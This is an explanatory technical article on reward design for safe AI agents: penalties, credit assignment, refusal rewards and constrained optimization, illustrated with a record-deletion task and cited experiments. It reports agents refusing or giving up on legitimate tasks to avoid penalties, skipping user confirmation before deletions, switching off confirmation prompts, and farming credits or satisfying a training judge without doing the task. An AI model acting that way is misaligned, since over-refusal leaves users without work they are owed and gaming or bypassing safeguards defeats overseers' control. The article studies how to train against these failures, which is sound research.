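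The proofs don't cover ordinary language models in general, so the experiments matter more here. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions that it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered, but this was a single run.

The clearest case of the trap comes from a penalty with no outcome reward at all. In terms of the formula above, the average reward is then −λv, and doing nothing is the best policy at any positive λ. Researchers tested this on theorem proving, with Qwen3-30B-A3B writing proofs one step at a time and a proof checker verifying each step. They compared five training signals and ran each one three times:

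| Training signal | Success at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Credit for any valid step | Survived in all three runs |
| Credit for steps that made progress | Survived in all three runs |
| The same credit, paid only if the proof succeeded | Survived in all three runs, most consistently |
| Penalty for invalid steps, no other reward | Near zero in all three runs |
| Penalty for invalid steps plus credit for progress | Near zero in two runs, 100% in one |

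The model that received only penalties could avoid errors by not attempting steps, and its success rate collapsed in every run, as the formula predicts. Adding a credit made success possible but far from reliable. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the combination of penalties and credit fails.

Some penalties are unsafe even with an outcome reward. The same researchers trained Qwen3-4B as an airline customer-service agent. Generic rules, such as confirming before a risky tool call, drove it into the trap within a few training iterations, because an agent can obey such a rule by never making the call. The consent rule in the deletion task has the same weakness.

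### One penalty per attempt or one per violation

Suppose the user wants three duplicate records deleted, and the agent must ask before deleting each one. Each question it skips raises its chance of finishing by 0.05. Under a binary cost with λ = 0.3, skipping the first question gains 0.05 and loses 0.3, so the agent should ask. But after one unconfirmed deletion, skipping the other two questions gains 0.1 with no further penalty, so training encourages the agent to keep breaking the rule. With a penalty for each violation, every skipped question gains 0.05 and loses 0.3, so asking is always better.

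Shen's penalty is binary. A breach stays in the history even if the agent repairs the damage before the attempt ends. This prevents the agent from erasing a violation, but it also means the penalty gives the agent no incentive to repair the damage.

Penalizing each violation makes the agent fall into the inaction trap at a smaller λ. If the agent completes 30% of its three-record tasks early in training and skips an average of 1.5 questions per attempt, stopping earns more than trying once λ exceeds 0.2, instead of 0.6. Longer tasks offer more chances to break a rule, so the agent would tend to give up on those first. One compromise is to cap the total penalty for an attempt. With λ = 0.3 and a cap of 0.9, each of the first three violations still adds to the penalty, but a single attempt with many violations can't dominate the update.

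In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) define a reward for computer-use agents that, instead of subtracting a penalty, multiplies the completion score (from 0 to 1) by 1 if the agent triggered no hazard and by 0 if it did. The result is never negative, so an agent can't score higher by doing nothing than by attempting the task. However, a failed attempt earns 0 whether or not the agent broke a rule, so this reward can't discourage violations in failed attempts, and most attempts fail early in training. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* also notes that two violations count no worse than one, because both give 0. Kang and colleagues didn't test how well the formula trains safe behavior, because they taught safety beforehand by imitation and used only ordinary tasks without added hazards in the reinforcement learning stage.

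### Design rules and what happens without them

The theorem-proving paper gives four rules for using penalties, based on these and other experiments. The right-hand column applies them to the deletion task.

| Rule | In the deletion task |
|---|---|
| Penalize a concrete action that a program can verify and that the outcome reward ignores | Pressing Delete when the log contains no confirmation |
| Keep the outcome reward, and use the penalty only to steer | The agent still earns 1 for removing the right record |
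| Pay a credit for the compliant action | The agent earns a small amount β for asking first |
| Make sure the agent can discover the compliant action and can't game the target | Show it a few examples of asking, and pay only for a question about the right record |

With the credit, asking earns 0.8 + β and skipping earns 0.9 − λ, so the agent prefers to ask when λ + β exceeds 0.1. A developer can therefore use a smaller λ, further from the point at which stopping earns more than trying. However, the agent may learn to collect the credit and do nothing else. With β = 0.2, an agent that asks and then stops earns 0.2, which is more than the early agent earns from trying when λ = 0.3. Giving β only when the deletion later succeeds would fix this, but an agent that asked and then failed for some other reason would get no credit.

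The full recipe attached penalties and credits to the actions that earned them. To find out which parts mattered, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on chains of four file operations, where the untrained model succeeded about 8% of the time. Without the credits, the model got no useful update in more of the training iterations, and its final success rate was lower. Combining penalties and credits into one total score, as O(τ) − λC(τ) does, doubled the number of attempts needed to reach a set success rate.

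The evidence on annealing, which means phasing out penalties and credits once the agent complies, is mixed. On the file tasks, annealing protected the final success rate, because an agent that kept receiving credits drifted toward long attempts full of unnecessary compliance. In theorem proving with a 4-billion-parameter model, phasing out a credit for progress made little difference. The annealed runs took 5.3 iterations to reach 90% success instead of 4.4, and ended at 99% instead of 100%. This is probably because progress in a proof is part of the task, so rewarding it for too long does little harm. A credit for asking questions is more like the credits in the file tasks, and if a developer left it on, the agent might ask too much.

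Demonstrations had the largest effect. In another file task, writing to a protected file silently failed unless the agent had first read an access-control file and requested access. The untrained model never read that file, even when its prompt stated the rule. Every method that relied on reward alone had a final success rate of zero, including one that gave a credit for the right action, because a credit can't reinforce an action the agent never takes. After a single demonstration, training reached a 100% success rate on held-out tasks.

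Some evidence also supports requiring a program to verify the target. On a customer-service task, the researchers penalized a 1.7-billion-parameter model using either a rule program or verdicts from a copy of the same model. The copy caught every violation, and about 94% of its flags were correct. Yet the model trained on its verdicts averaged 0.94 violations per attempt and completed no tasks, while the model trained with the rule program averaged 0.38 violations and completed 33% of tasks. The 33% completion rate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points over three runs, but the result suggests that a detector can seem accurate and still be a poor source of penalties. None of these experiments took place in a browser.

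### Stopping, refusing and asking the user

An agent that doesn't simply carry out a request can stop, refuse, or ask the user and carry on once it has an answer. Stopping and refusing both end the attempt with the task undone, but refusing gives the user a reason. A reward based only on completion is the same for both. In the deletion task, they each earn 0, and asking earns 0.8 on average because the agent usually goes on to finish.

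An agent should refuse when the user wants something harmful, but refusing is usually the wrong response to a rule about how to do a legitimate task. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) describes this as a matter of scope, since a refusal blocks the whole task, whereas safe behavior usually means doing the task within the limits the user authorized. An employee who refused every deletion would never delete the wrong customer, but would also leave the employer's legitimate deletions undone.

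A penalized reward needs to account for the kind of task. If the program checks only completion, an agent earns 1 − λ for carrying out a harmful request and 0 for refusing it. Refusing earns more only if λ exceeds 1, and a penalty that large would also lead many early agents to give up on legitimate tasks. It's simpler to count refusal as success on harmful requests, so that refusing earns 1.

Kang and colleagues separate their training data into examples of an agent completing an ordinary task, avoiding a hazard such as a phishing page and then finishing, and refusing a harmful request. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, which worked from screenshots of a desktop computer. The refusals accounted for most of its improvement at avoiding attacks, while the examples of continuing safely preserved more of its ability to complete tasks. They also describe earlier work by Sha and colleagues (2025), whose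 agents learned to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. The deletion task calls for this kind of confirmation.

### Rewarding refusal without a fixed score

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) made refusal one of the agent's actions and trained the agent to decide when to refuse. Its method, MOSAIC, is for agents that call software tools, not browser agents. At each step the agent writes a plan and can add a separate safety check. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer or refuses. Refusing ends the attempt. The agent can also pause to ask for clarification.

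The reward for an attempt is

$$R(\tau) = r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{fmt}} - p_{\text{len}}$$

A judge model, GPT-4o, determines the alignment term, r_align. The agent attempts each task four times, and the judge compares the attempts in pairs. An attempt gets 1 point for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie, for a total between 0 and 3. The format term, r_fmt, is worth up to 2 points, as much as winning two of the three comparisons. The length penalty, p_len, is 0 for turns of up to 400 tokens and then grows in proportion to the excess, so a 600-token turn loses 0.5. The weights are fixed, as λ is in a simple penalty.

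There is no separate penalty for violations. The judge's instructions are to prefer immediate refusal of harmful tasks, mark down refusals of harmless ones, and favor helpful completion in borderline cases. The score for doing nothing therefore now depends on what the other attempts did, instead of being fixed at 0.

This approach can still reward unnecessary refusals. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of research on sound-wave therapy. The best attempt found and read a relevant file, and scored 2.5. An attempt that refused on medical grounds scored 2, while two that answered from memory scored 1 and 0.5. The refusal scored above the group's average of 1.5, so, leaving aside format and length, training made refusing this harmless request more likely.

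Agarwal and colleagues trained three models on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of about 2,000 tool-use tasks, and tested them on other benchmarks. AgentHarm pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones. Agent Security Bench tests whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in a request or a tool's output, and it also includes ordinary tasks. Each cell gives the figure before and after training:

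| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| Score on harmless tasks not refused | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.75 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, Agent Security Bench | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

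Training made Qwen2.5-7B safer but slightly increased its unnecessary refusals. Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless tasks before training. Training made it much more useful but somewhat less safe. It also obeyed 28% of the malicious instructions planted in user requests, up from 19%.

The result for Qwen3-4B-Thinking is less clear. Its completion rate on ordinary tasks nearly doubled, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to fewer unproductive loops of reasoning. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, its score on the tasks it didn't refuse improved, but it refused more of them. If refusals count as 0, its overall score fell from about 0.57 to 0.54, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from about 0.44 to 0.52 and Phi-4's from about 0.44 to 0.61.

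Comparing attempts in pairs seemed to help. When the judge rated each attempt on its own as appropriate or inappropriate, Qwen2.5-7B refused 79% of harmful tasks instead of 87%, and its harm score was 0.14 instead of 0.09. It also refused fewer harmless tasks, 10% instead of 15%, so some of the difference arises because pairwise comparison made the model more likely to refuse in general. Removing the separate safety check lowered refusals of harmful tasks to 59%. Without that check, the agent obeyed more of the instructions planted in user requests (49% instead of 42%) but fewer of those planted in tool outputs (24% instead of 33%).

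## Charging the penalty to the step that earned it

Subtracting a penalty from an attempt's score sets how much a violation counts, but it doesn't determine which of the agent's actions become less likely. Suppose the agent has to delete a duplicate customer record and add a note to the remaining one. It opens the duplicate at step 1, deletes it at step 2 without asking the user, adds the note at step 3, and declares the task done at step 4. The task succeeds, so the outcome reward is 1, and the violation at step 2 carries a penalty of 0.5.

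### Three ways to score the same four steps

Plain GRPO gives every step the trajectory's total score, which is 0.5. A second scheme, called reward-to-go, gives each step only the rewards that arrive at that step or later:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

Here r_2 = −0.5, r_4 = 1 and the other rewards are 0. Steps 1 and 2 get 0.5, while steps 3 and 4 get 1 because they came after the violation and could not have caused it. A third scheme applies the penalty separately from the outcome reward, and only to the offending action. Every step gets the outcome reward of 1, and only step 2 loses 0.5.

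The direction of the update depends on the baseline. Assume that the agent completes 80% of its attempts and skips the question in 40% of them, and that skipping doesn't change its chance of finishing. It then earns 0.6 on average from the start, and 0.8 from step 3 onward. The table gives each step's score, with the advantage in brackets:

| Step | Trajectory score | Reward-to-go | Separate channel |
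|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the duplicate | 0.5 (−0.1) | 0.5 (−0.1) | 1 (+0.2) |
| 2. Deletes it without asking | 0.5 (−0.1) | 0.5 (−0.1) | 0.5 (−0.3) |
| 3. Adds the note | 0.5 (−0.1) | 1 (+0.2) | 1 (+0.2) |
| 4. Declares the task done | 0.5 (−0.1) | 1 (+0.2) | 1 (+0.2) |

The trajectory score discourages adding the note, even though adding it was the right thing to do. This error is noise rather than a lasting bias, because the agent also adds the note in attempts where it asked first, and those attempts encourage it. The errors cancel over enough attempts, but browser attempts are slow and expensive, so a developer may not have enough of them. Reward-to-go removes the penalty's noise from the steps after the violation but not from the steps before it.

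The separate channel has the least noise, but it can assign credit wrongly, and more attempts don't correct the error. Suppose at step 1 the agent also switched off the application's confirmation prompts, which made it much more likely to delete without asking. The separate channel reinforces that step like any other step in a successful attempt, because the penalty is never applied to it. Reward-to-go would eventually discourage the step, because attempts with the prompts switched off would receive less reward on average.

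A value model can combine the strengths of both. A step's advantage is then the reward it received plus the change in the model's prediction, V:

$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

In the original example, V is 0.6 before steps 1 and 2 and 0.8 afterwards, so opening the duplicate gets 0 and the deletion gets −0.5 + 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.3. If step 1 instead switches off the prompts and this raises the chance of a violation to 80%, V falls to 0.4 after that step. Switching off the prompts then gets −0.2 and the deletion gets −0.1, so the blame is divided between them. This method requires an accurate value model. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) makes accuracy easier to achieve by crediting whole segments of a tool-using attempt instead of single tokens, so the model has to predict value at fewer than ten points.

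### Errors that surface later

A judge model can also trace a violation back to its source. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to buy item A and pay only by gift card. The agent selects item B at step 1 and checks B's stock at step 2. It then learns of the mismatch but keeps using B at step 3, switches back to A at step 4, and pays by credit card at step 5.

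Penalizing every step that involved the wrong item would punish step 2, even though the agent couldn't yet see the mismatch. The ECHO method gives step 2 no penalty of its own and splits the penalty for the wrong item equally between steps 1 and 3. Step 4 earns a credit for the repair, capped at a fraction of step 1's penalty so that the agent can't increase its total reward by making mistakes and fixing them. The credit card payment gets a separate penalty.

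The judge first reads the whole attempt to find suspicious steps. It then assesses each one using only what the agent could see at the time, because hindsight would make many reasonable decisions look careless. Splitting the penalty equally among the steps at fault is a convention, since we can't tell from a single attempt how much each decision contributed.

Diao and colleagues tested ECHO on six tool-use benchmarks, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each size, it had the best score on five of the six benchmarks. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.8, compared with 33.1 for the best competitor and 15.8 for the untrained model. The competitors came from other projects with their own training environments, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of credit assignment. The benchmarks also measure overall task performance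 without counting violations separately, and none involves a browser.

### How violations restore a missing update

GRPO can assign credit only if the attempts in a group have different rewards. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, the source of the theorem-proving and file-operation experiments described earlier, analyze when a penalty supplies the difference. For attempt i, the reward is R_i = O_i − λC_i. Subtracting the group average from each term gives

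$$R_i - \bar{R} = (O_i - \bar{O}) - \lambda\,(C_i - \bar{C})$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the group gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(C) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(O, C)$$

If every attempt in a group fails or every attempt succeeds, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are 0. Training on the outcome alone then makes no update. With a penalty, λ²Var(C) remains, and it is positive whenever C differs between attempts.

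Suppose five attempts all succeed, but two of them skip the question. With λ = 0.5, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.245, so the attempts that ask get an advantage of +0.82 and those that don't get −1.22. The agent can therefore still learn to ask even when it succeeds on every attempt.

If all five attempts fail instead, every reward is lower by 1 and the advantages are the same. The variance is still positive, so there is still an update, but it now favors any failure without a violation, including giving up immediately. This can lead to the inaction trap.

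The covariance term matters when breaking the rule helps the agent finish. Suppose that two of four attempts succeed, and that only those two broke the rule. Var(O), Var(C) and Cov(O, C) are then all 0.25, and the formula reduces to 0.25(1 − λ)². With λ = 1, the penalty cancels the outcome reward, so all four rewards are 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group, even though the attempts differ in both success and compliance. Keeping the penalty and the outcome reward separate avoids this.

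Groups with equal outcomes can be common. When Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B on the file-operation tasks with an outcome reward alone, 65% of training iterations made no update because every attempt had failed. Discarding such groups and sampling new ones lowered the share to 54%, but required generating 5.6 times as many attempts as training used. Attaching penalties and credits to individual actions lowered that share to 8% without extra attempts.

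Kang and colleagues also discard groups with equal rewards when they train their computer-use agent. This loses nothing without a safety penalty, but a developer who added one would have to compare total rewards instead of outcomes. Otherwise, the filter would discard groups in which only the violations differ.

### Separate signals for outcomes and actions

Li and Shi's method has two channels. The outcome channel compares attempts in the usual way and sends each attempt's advantage to all its tokens. In the action channel, a rule program reads the state before each action and the action itself. If the action breaks a rule, the tokens that make up that action receive −λ. If it does something the rules require, such as checking a precondition, its tokens receive +β. In outline, the advantage of token k in attempt i is

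$$A_{i,k} = \hat{A}^{\text{outcome}}_i + \hat{A}^{\text{action}}_{i,k}$$

The hats indicate that each channel is normalized separately before the two are added. Few actions trigger a rule, so in a combined score the variation in outcomes could easily outweigh the penalties. Normalization can also distort the penalty weight. In the earlier example, the tokens that open the duplicate and add the note get credit for the success, while those that delete the record get the same credit minus the penalty.

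Some pipelines would spread a penalty even more thinly than plain GRPO. Kang and colleagues divide each trajectory's advantage by its number of steps so that long attempts don't dominate training. If the trajectory's score included a penalty for a deletion, every step in a 40-step attempt, including the deletion itself, would receive only a fortieth of that penalty.

Training on the file-operation tasks was slower with a combined score, which is direct evidence for keeping the safety penalty and the task reward separate. Ending a negative example at the forbidden call also limits which steps are penalized.

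### Results on simulated tasks and shell commands

Li and Shi tested the full method on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as "read a file before changing it" and "don't repeat a request that was just refused." Agents trained on outcomes alone learned the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt. With the second channel, nearly all attempts followed the rules, task success stayed high, and the agents took about as many actions as before. The result held across five runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, and for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

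The full method also included demonstrations and annealing. Without the demonstrations and the credits, training didn't reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant. The near-perfect compliance is therefore evidence for the whole method, not for the placement of the penalty alone.

They also used TerminalBench, in which an agent issues real shell commands inside a container. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B over five runs, with standard deviations:

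| Measure | Outcome and penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by more than 80% while the agent took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop didn't come from the agent stopping work. The difference in task success is well within the variation between runs.

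However, both agents failed about nine times out of ten. An agent that rarely succeeds also rarely succeeds by breaking a rule, so the covariance term is presumably close to zero here. The result shows that a penalty can remove harmful actions that contribute little to success, but it is weaker evidence that a penalty would work on a capable agent that finishes more often when it skips a safeguard. The actions were also shell commands rather than browser actions. A program can easily recognize a recursive deletion, but it may not easily recognize a harmful click on a web page.

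An experiment on software repair shows how much an agent can learn from groups in which every attempt fails. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With credits for running tests and editing code, and penalties for repeating failed commands and leaving edits untested, it reached 6.5 productive actions in one run and 11.4 in another. The increase is unsurprising because the credits directly rewarded some of these actions, but the penalized behaviors also became rarer. Even so, the model fixed essentially no bugs under either training signal.

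### Rewarding and penalizing search queries

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, EACL 2026) trained agents that search a copy of Wikipedia up to three times before answering. The violations are harmful answers and harmful search queries. In one example, a user requests effective methods of discrimination. An agent trained without query rewards searched for common methods of discrimination and gave a harmful answer. The agent trained with query rewards searched for ways to combat discrimination instead.

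The training data mixed 79,168 ordinary questions with 12,204 harmful requests. On an ordinary question, the agent got 1 point for a correct answer, minus 0.1 for bad formatting. On a harmful request, a judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored both the answer and the queries. Leaving out formatting, the reward at token i was

$$r_i = \lambda_s \times \begin{cases} s_{\text{final}} & \text{at the last token} \\ \lambda_q\,\eta^{\,t-1}\,v(q_t) & \text{at the closing token of query } t \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

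The final score was −1.5 for an unsafe answer and between 1 and 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it was. The query score v was +1 for a safe query and −3.5 for an unsafe one. The weights were λ_s = 0.5 and λ_q = 0.01, and η = 0.9 slightly reduced the scores of later queries. An unsafe answer reduced the reward by 0.75, while an unsafe first query reduced it by only 0.0175. A bare refusal added 0.5 and a fully helpful safe answer added 2, so refusing was better than causing harm but much worse than answering safely and helpfully.

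Zhan and colleagues trained the agents with PPO, whose advantages depend on later rewards. The query reward can therefore affect the query and the reasoning before it, but not the answer after it. This is closer to reward-to-go than to Li and Shi's separate channel. The update excludes the retrieved documents because the model didn't write them.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three columns show the percentage of harmful answers to three sets of harmful requests, and the last three show the percentage of correct answers to ordinary questions. RRB is the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, and WildTeaming consists of requests disguised to get around safety training.

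| Agent | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 45.5 | 28.1 | 30.7 |
| Trained on ordinary questions only | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 | 54.9 | 38.3 | 38.7 |
| Full method | 6.7 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 54.9 | 39.8 | 40.8 |
| No query rewards | 10.2 | 9.5 | 23.8 | 54.7 | 37.7 | 37.3 |
| No helpfulness scores | 5.8 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 54.5 | 38.5 | 37.6 |
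| Neither | 4.8 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 54.6 | 37.0 | 32.3 |

The full method reduced harmful answers without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. Most of the reduction came from the reward on the final answer. Averaged over the three sets, the harmful rate fell from 52.0% to 14.5% without query rewards and to 8.5% with them. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct also improved, but it still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the WildTeaming requests.

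A reward for a safe intermediate step can make the final result less safe. The effect of the query rewards depended on whether the judge scored the final answer for helpfulness. With helpfulness scores, adding query rewards reduced harm and cut the share of RRB requests on which the agent searched from 41.9% to 21.8%. Without helpfulness scores, adding them increased harm on all three sets, and the share rose from 15.3% to 31.9%, because the agent had been refusing bluntly and rarely searching, and the bonus for safe queries encouraged it to search more.

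The agent with neither component had the lowest harmful rates, but its safe answers were also less helpful (2.04 out of 4 on RRB, compared with 2.76 for the full method). Even the full method increased refusals on 300 harmless prompts that sound harmful, from 1.0% for the agent trained only on ordinary questions to 12.1%.

Unsafe queries and harmful answers often occurred together. But for the agent trained only on ordinary questions, blocking unsafe queries lowered the harmful rate on RRB only from 32.4% to 30.5%. Much of the harm evidently didn't depend on those queries, which is a reason to keep penalizing harmful answers as well as unsafe queries.

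The ablation removes the query reward altogether, so it doesn't test where that reward should go. A test of credit assignment would keep the same reward and move it to the last token. In a revised version of the paper, Zhan and colleagues added a GRPO run, which had harmful rates of 1.0%, 0.5% and 0.6% on the three sets. If this run used one total score per attempt, as basic GRPO does, it achieved these low rates without the exact placement of the query rewards.

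The revised version also gives much lower harmful rates for the 7-billion-parameter PPO agent than the conference version, at 2.2%, 0.2% and 1.9%. Both versions include the same check with a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which found rates of 7.2%, 5.9% and 15.7%. These are close to the conference figures, which therefore seem more reliable. The check also matters because GPT-OSS-20B scored the agent in both training and testing, and an agent can learn to satisfy the judge used to train it.

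Differences in setup may explain why Li and Shi got poor results from judge models. In one of their experiments, on simulated airline customer service, Qwen3-4B was better than a set of rules at spotting its own failed attempts. But when they used its verdicts as a training reward, its task reward fell to zero, while training on outcomes alone raised it to 0.50. That judge was a copy of the small model being trained. Zhan and colleagues used a larger, separate judge, gave its query verdicts very little weight, and rewarded a safe, helpful answer much more.

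### Step-level credit on websites

Other methods assign credit for task success to individual steps, and some of them have results from web tasks. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced GiGPO, which looks for situations that occur more than once in a group of attempts. If several attempts reach the same search-results page, GiGPO compares what the agent did next in each case. An action's return is the sum of later rewards, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay:

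$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k, \qquad A_t = A^{\text{trajectory}} + \omega\,A^{\text{step}}_t$$

The step advantage compares R_t with the average return of all actions taken from the same state, and ω sets its weight. This comparison needs no value model or extra attempts, and it takes about half a second in a training iteration of about six minutes.

*TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) merges recorded attempts into a tree. Two pages count as the same state if they have the same address and either the same screenshot or the same effective actions since the address changed. Trajectory labels can mark the same action in the same state as good in one attempt and bad in another. This happened for 39% of labels in the paper's data from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on 136 real websites, and 27% in C-WebShop, a set of 50 shopping tasks on Taobao. TGPO uses the tree to replace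 these labels with scores for individual actions, then trains the agent to prefer the higher-scoring of two actions at each branch, with more weight on branches where the scores differ more.

The table compares success rates under trajectory credit and step credit. WebShop is a simulated shopping site. The TGPO comparisons use KTO, which trains on examples labeled good or bad, with and without labels from the tree.

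| Method | Setting | Model | Trajectory credit | Step credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| GiGPO | WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| Tree labels | Online-Mind2Web | Qwen3-14B | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| Tree labels | C-WebShop | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.9% | 77.6% |

The full TGPO method reached 38.4% on Online-Mind2Web and 78.6% on C-WebShop. Crediting individual steps helps web agents complete tasks, but neither paper measured violations or trained with a safety cost. The experiments that did use penalties were run in shells, simulated tool environments and a search system, not on web pages.

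Adding a cost to GiGPO looks straightforward, because r_t can include −λc_t. Suppose two attempts reach the same record page, and one deletes the record at once while the other asks first. GiGPO would compare these two actions. With γ = 0.95 and no penalty, deleting has a return of 0.95 and asking 0.90, because asking delays success by a step. GiGPO would therefore discourage asking. Penalizing the immediate deletion by more than about 0.05 would reverse this.

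The harder problem is deciding when two states are the same. Feng and colleagues note that small differences between pages can prevent a match, in which case GiGPO falls back to ordinary GRPO. For safety, a false match is worse. If the user confirms a deletion in a separate chat window, the page doesn't change, so TGPO could merge the states before and after the confirmation and give the permitted and forbidden deletions the same score. TGPO also subtracts 1 point when an agent returns to an earlier state, so it might penalize asking for confirmation as a redundant step. A safety-aware version would have to include both the page and the user's permissions in the state.

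## Setting a violation budget instead of a penalty weight

Wherever the penalty is applied, someone still has to choose its weight, λ. An employer can probably say that a web agent may delete a record without asking in at most 2% of attempts, but is unlikely to know how much task reward to subtract for each such deletion. In a constrained formulation, the developer sets the 2% limit and the training algorithm searches for a suitable λ.

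### The constrained decision problem

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe it as an ordinary decision problem with a set of added costs and a limit on each. For the deletion task, it could look like this:

| Part | Symbol | In the deletion task |
|---|---|---|
| State | s_t | The current page, the conversation with the user and the agent's earlier actions |
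| Action | a_t | A click, some typed text or a question to the user |
| Transition | P(s_{t+1} \| s_t, a_t) | How the application or the user responds |
| Task reward | O(τ) | 1 if the right record is gone at the end |
| Costs | C_1(τ), C_2(τ) | 1 if the agent deleted without asking; 1 if it opened a financial report |
| Budgets | d_1, d_2 | 0.02 and 0.05 |

"Markov" means the state contains everything that affects what happens next and how much an action counts against the violation budget, so it includes the conversation as well as the page.

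*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes ordinary text generation in the same way, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. In that setting a token changes only the text, but when a web agent finishes writing a click command, the website changes too.

The goal is to complete as many tasks as possible while keeping every average cost within its budget:

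$$\max_\theta\; J_O(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\theta) \le d_i \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

Here θ is the model's weights, J_O is the average of O(τ) over the trajectories the model produces, J_{C_i} is the average of cost i over the same trajectories, and m is the number of costs. With a binary cost, J_{C_i} is the share of trajectories that contain a violation.

Training algorithms can't easily work with "subject to", so most of them use the Lagrangian, which moves the constraints into the objective:

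$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_\theta\; \Big[\, J_O(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \big(J_{C_i}(\theta) - d_i\big) \Big]$$

Each cost has its own multiplier λ_i. While the multipliers stay fixed, the terms λ_i d_i are constants, so the agent maximizes the penalized reward O(τ) − Σλ_iC_i(τ). The minimization over λ raises λ_i when its cost is over budget, because that lowers the expression, and reduces λ_i until it reaches 0 when the cost is under budget.

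### One pass through the training loop

Training alternates between the agent and the multipliers:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks.
2. A checker scores each outcome, detectors record the costs, and the algorithm averages each cost over the batch to get an estimate Ĉ_i.
3. The algorithm updates the agent on the penalized reward, using the current multipliers.
4. It updates each multiplier with a step size η:

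$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(\hat{C}_i - d_i)\big)$$

A small budget makes the multiplier rise quickly and fall slowly. Suppose the budget is 0.02, the step size is 0.5, and 30% of the attempts in a batch contain an unconfirmed deletion. The multiplier rises by 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.14. If later batches have a violation rate of 1%, each one changes the multiplier by 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.02) = −0.005, so it takes 28 of them to undo the first increase. Even a batch with no violations lowers the multiplier by only 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01.

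With a small budget, the violation rate is also hard to measure. If the true rate is exactly 2%, about 13% of batches of 100 attempts contain no violation at all. A moving average over several batches reduces this noise but makes the multiplier slower to react.

### When a fixed penalty selects the same agent

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that fixed weights and budgets trace the same set of best trade-offs between reward and cost. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget (Slater's condition). It covers policies of any form, and the result holds approximately for neural networks flexible enough to imitate them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives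 a counterexample for agents that must meet the budget in the worst of several possible environments, which might matter when websites change after training.

In the deletion task, the skilled agent succeeds in 90% of attempts when it skips the question and 80% when it asks. If it skips in a fraction x of attempts, its completion rate is 0.8 + 0.1x and its violation rate is x. With a budget of 0.02, the best it can do is x = 0.02, which gives a completion rate of 80.2%. The Lagrangian is

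$$0.8 + 0.1x - \lambda(x - 0.02)$$

This is largest when the agent always asks for λ above 0.1, and when it always skips for λ below 0.1. At λ = 0.1, x cancels out, leaving a value of 0.802. That matches the best achievable completion rate, as the theorem guarantees, but a weight of 0.1 gives the agent no reason to choose x = 0.02 over x = 1.

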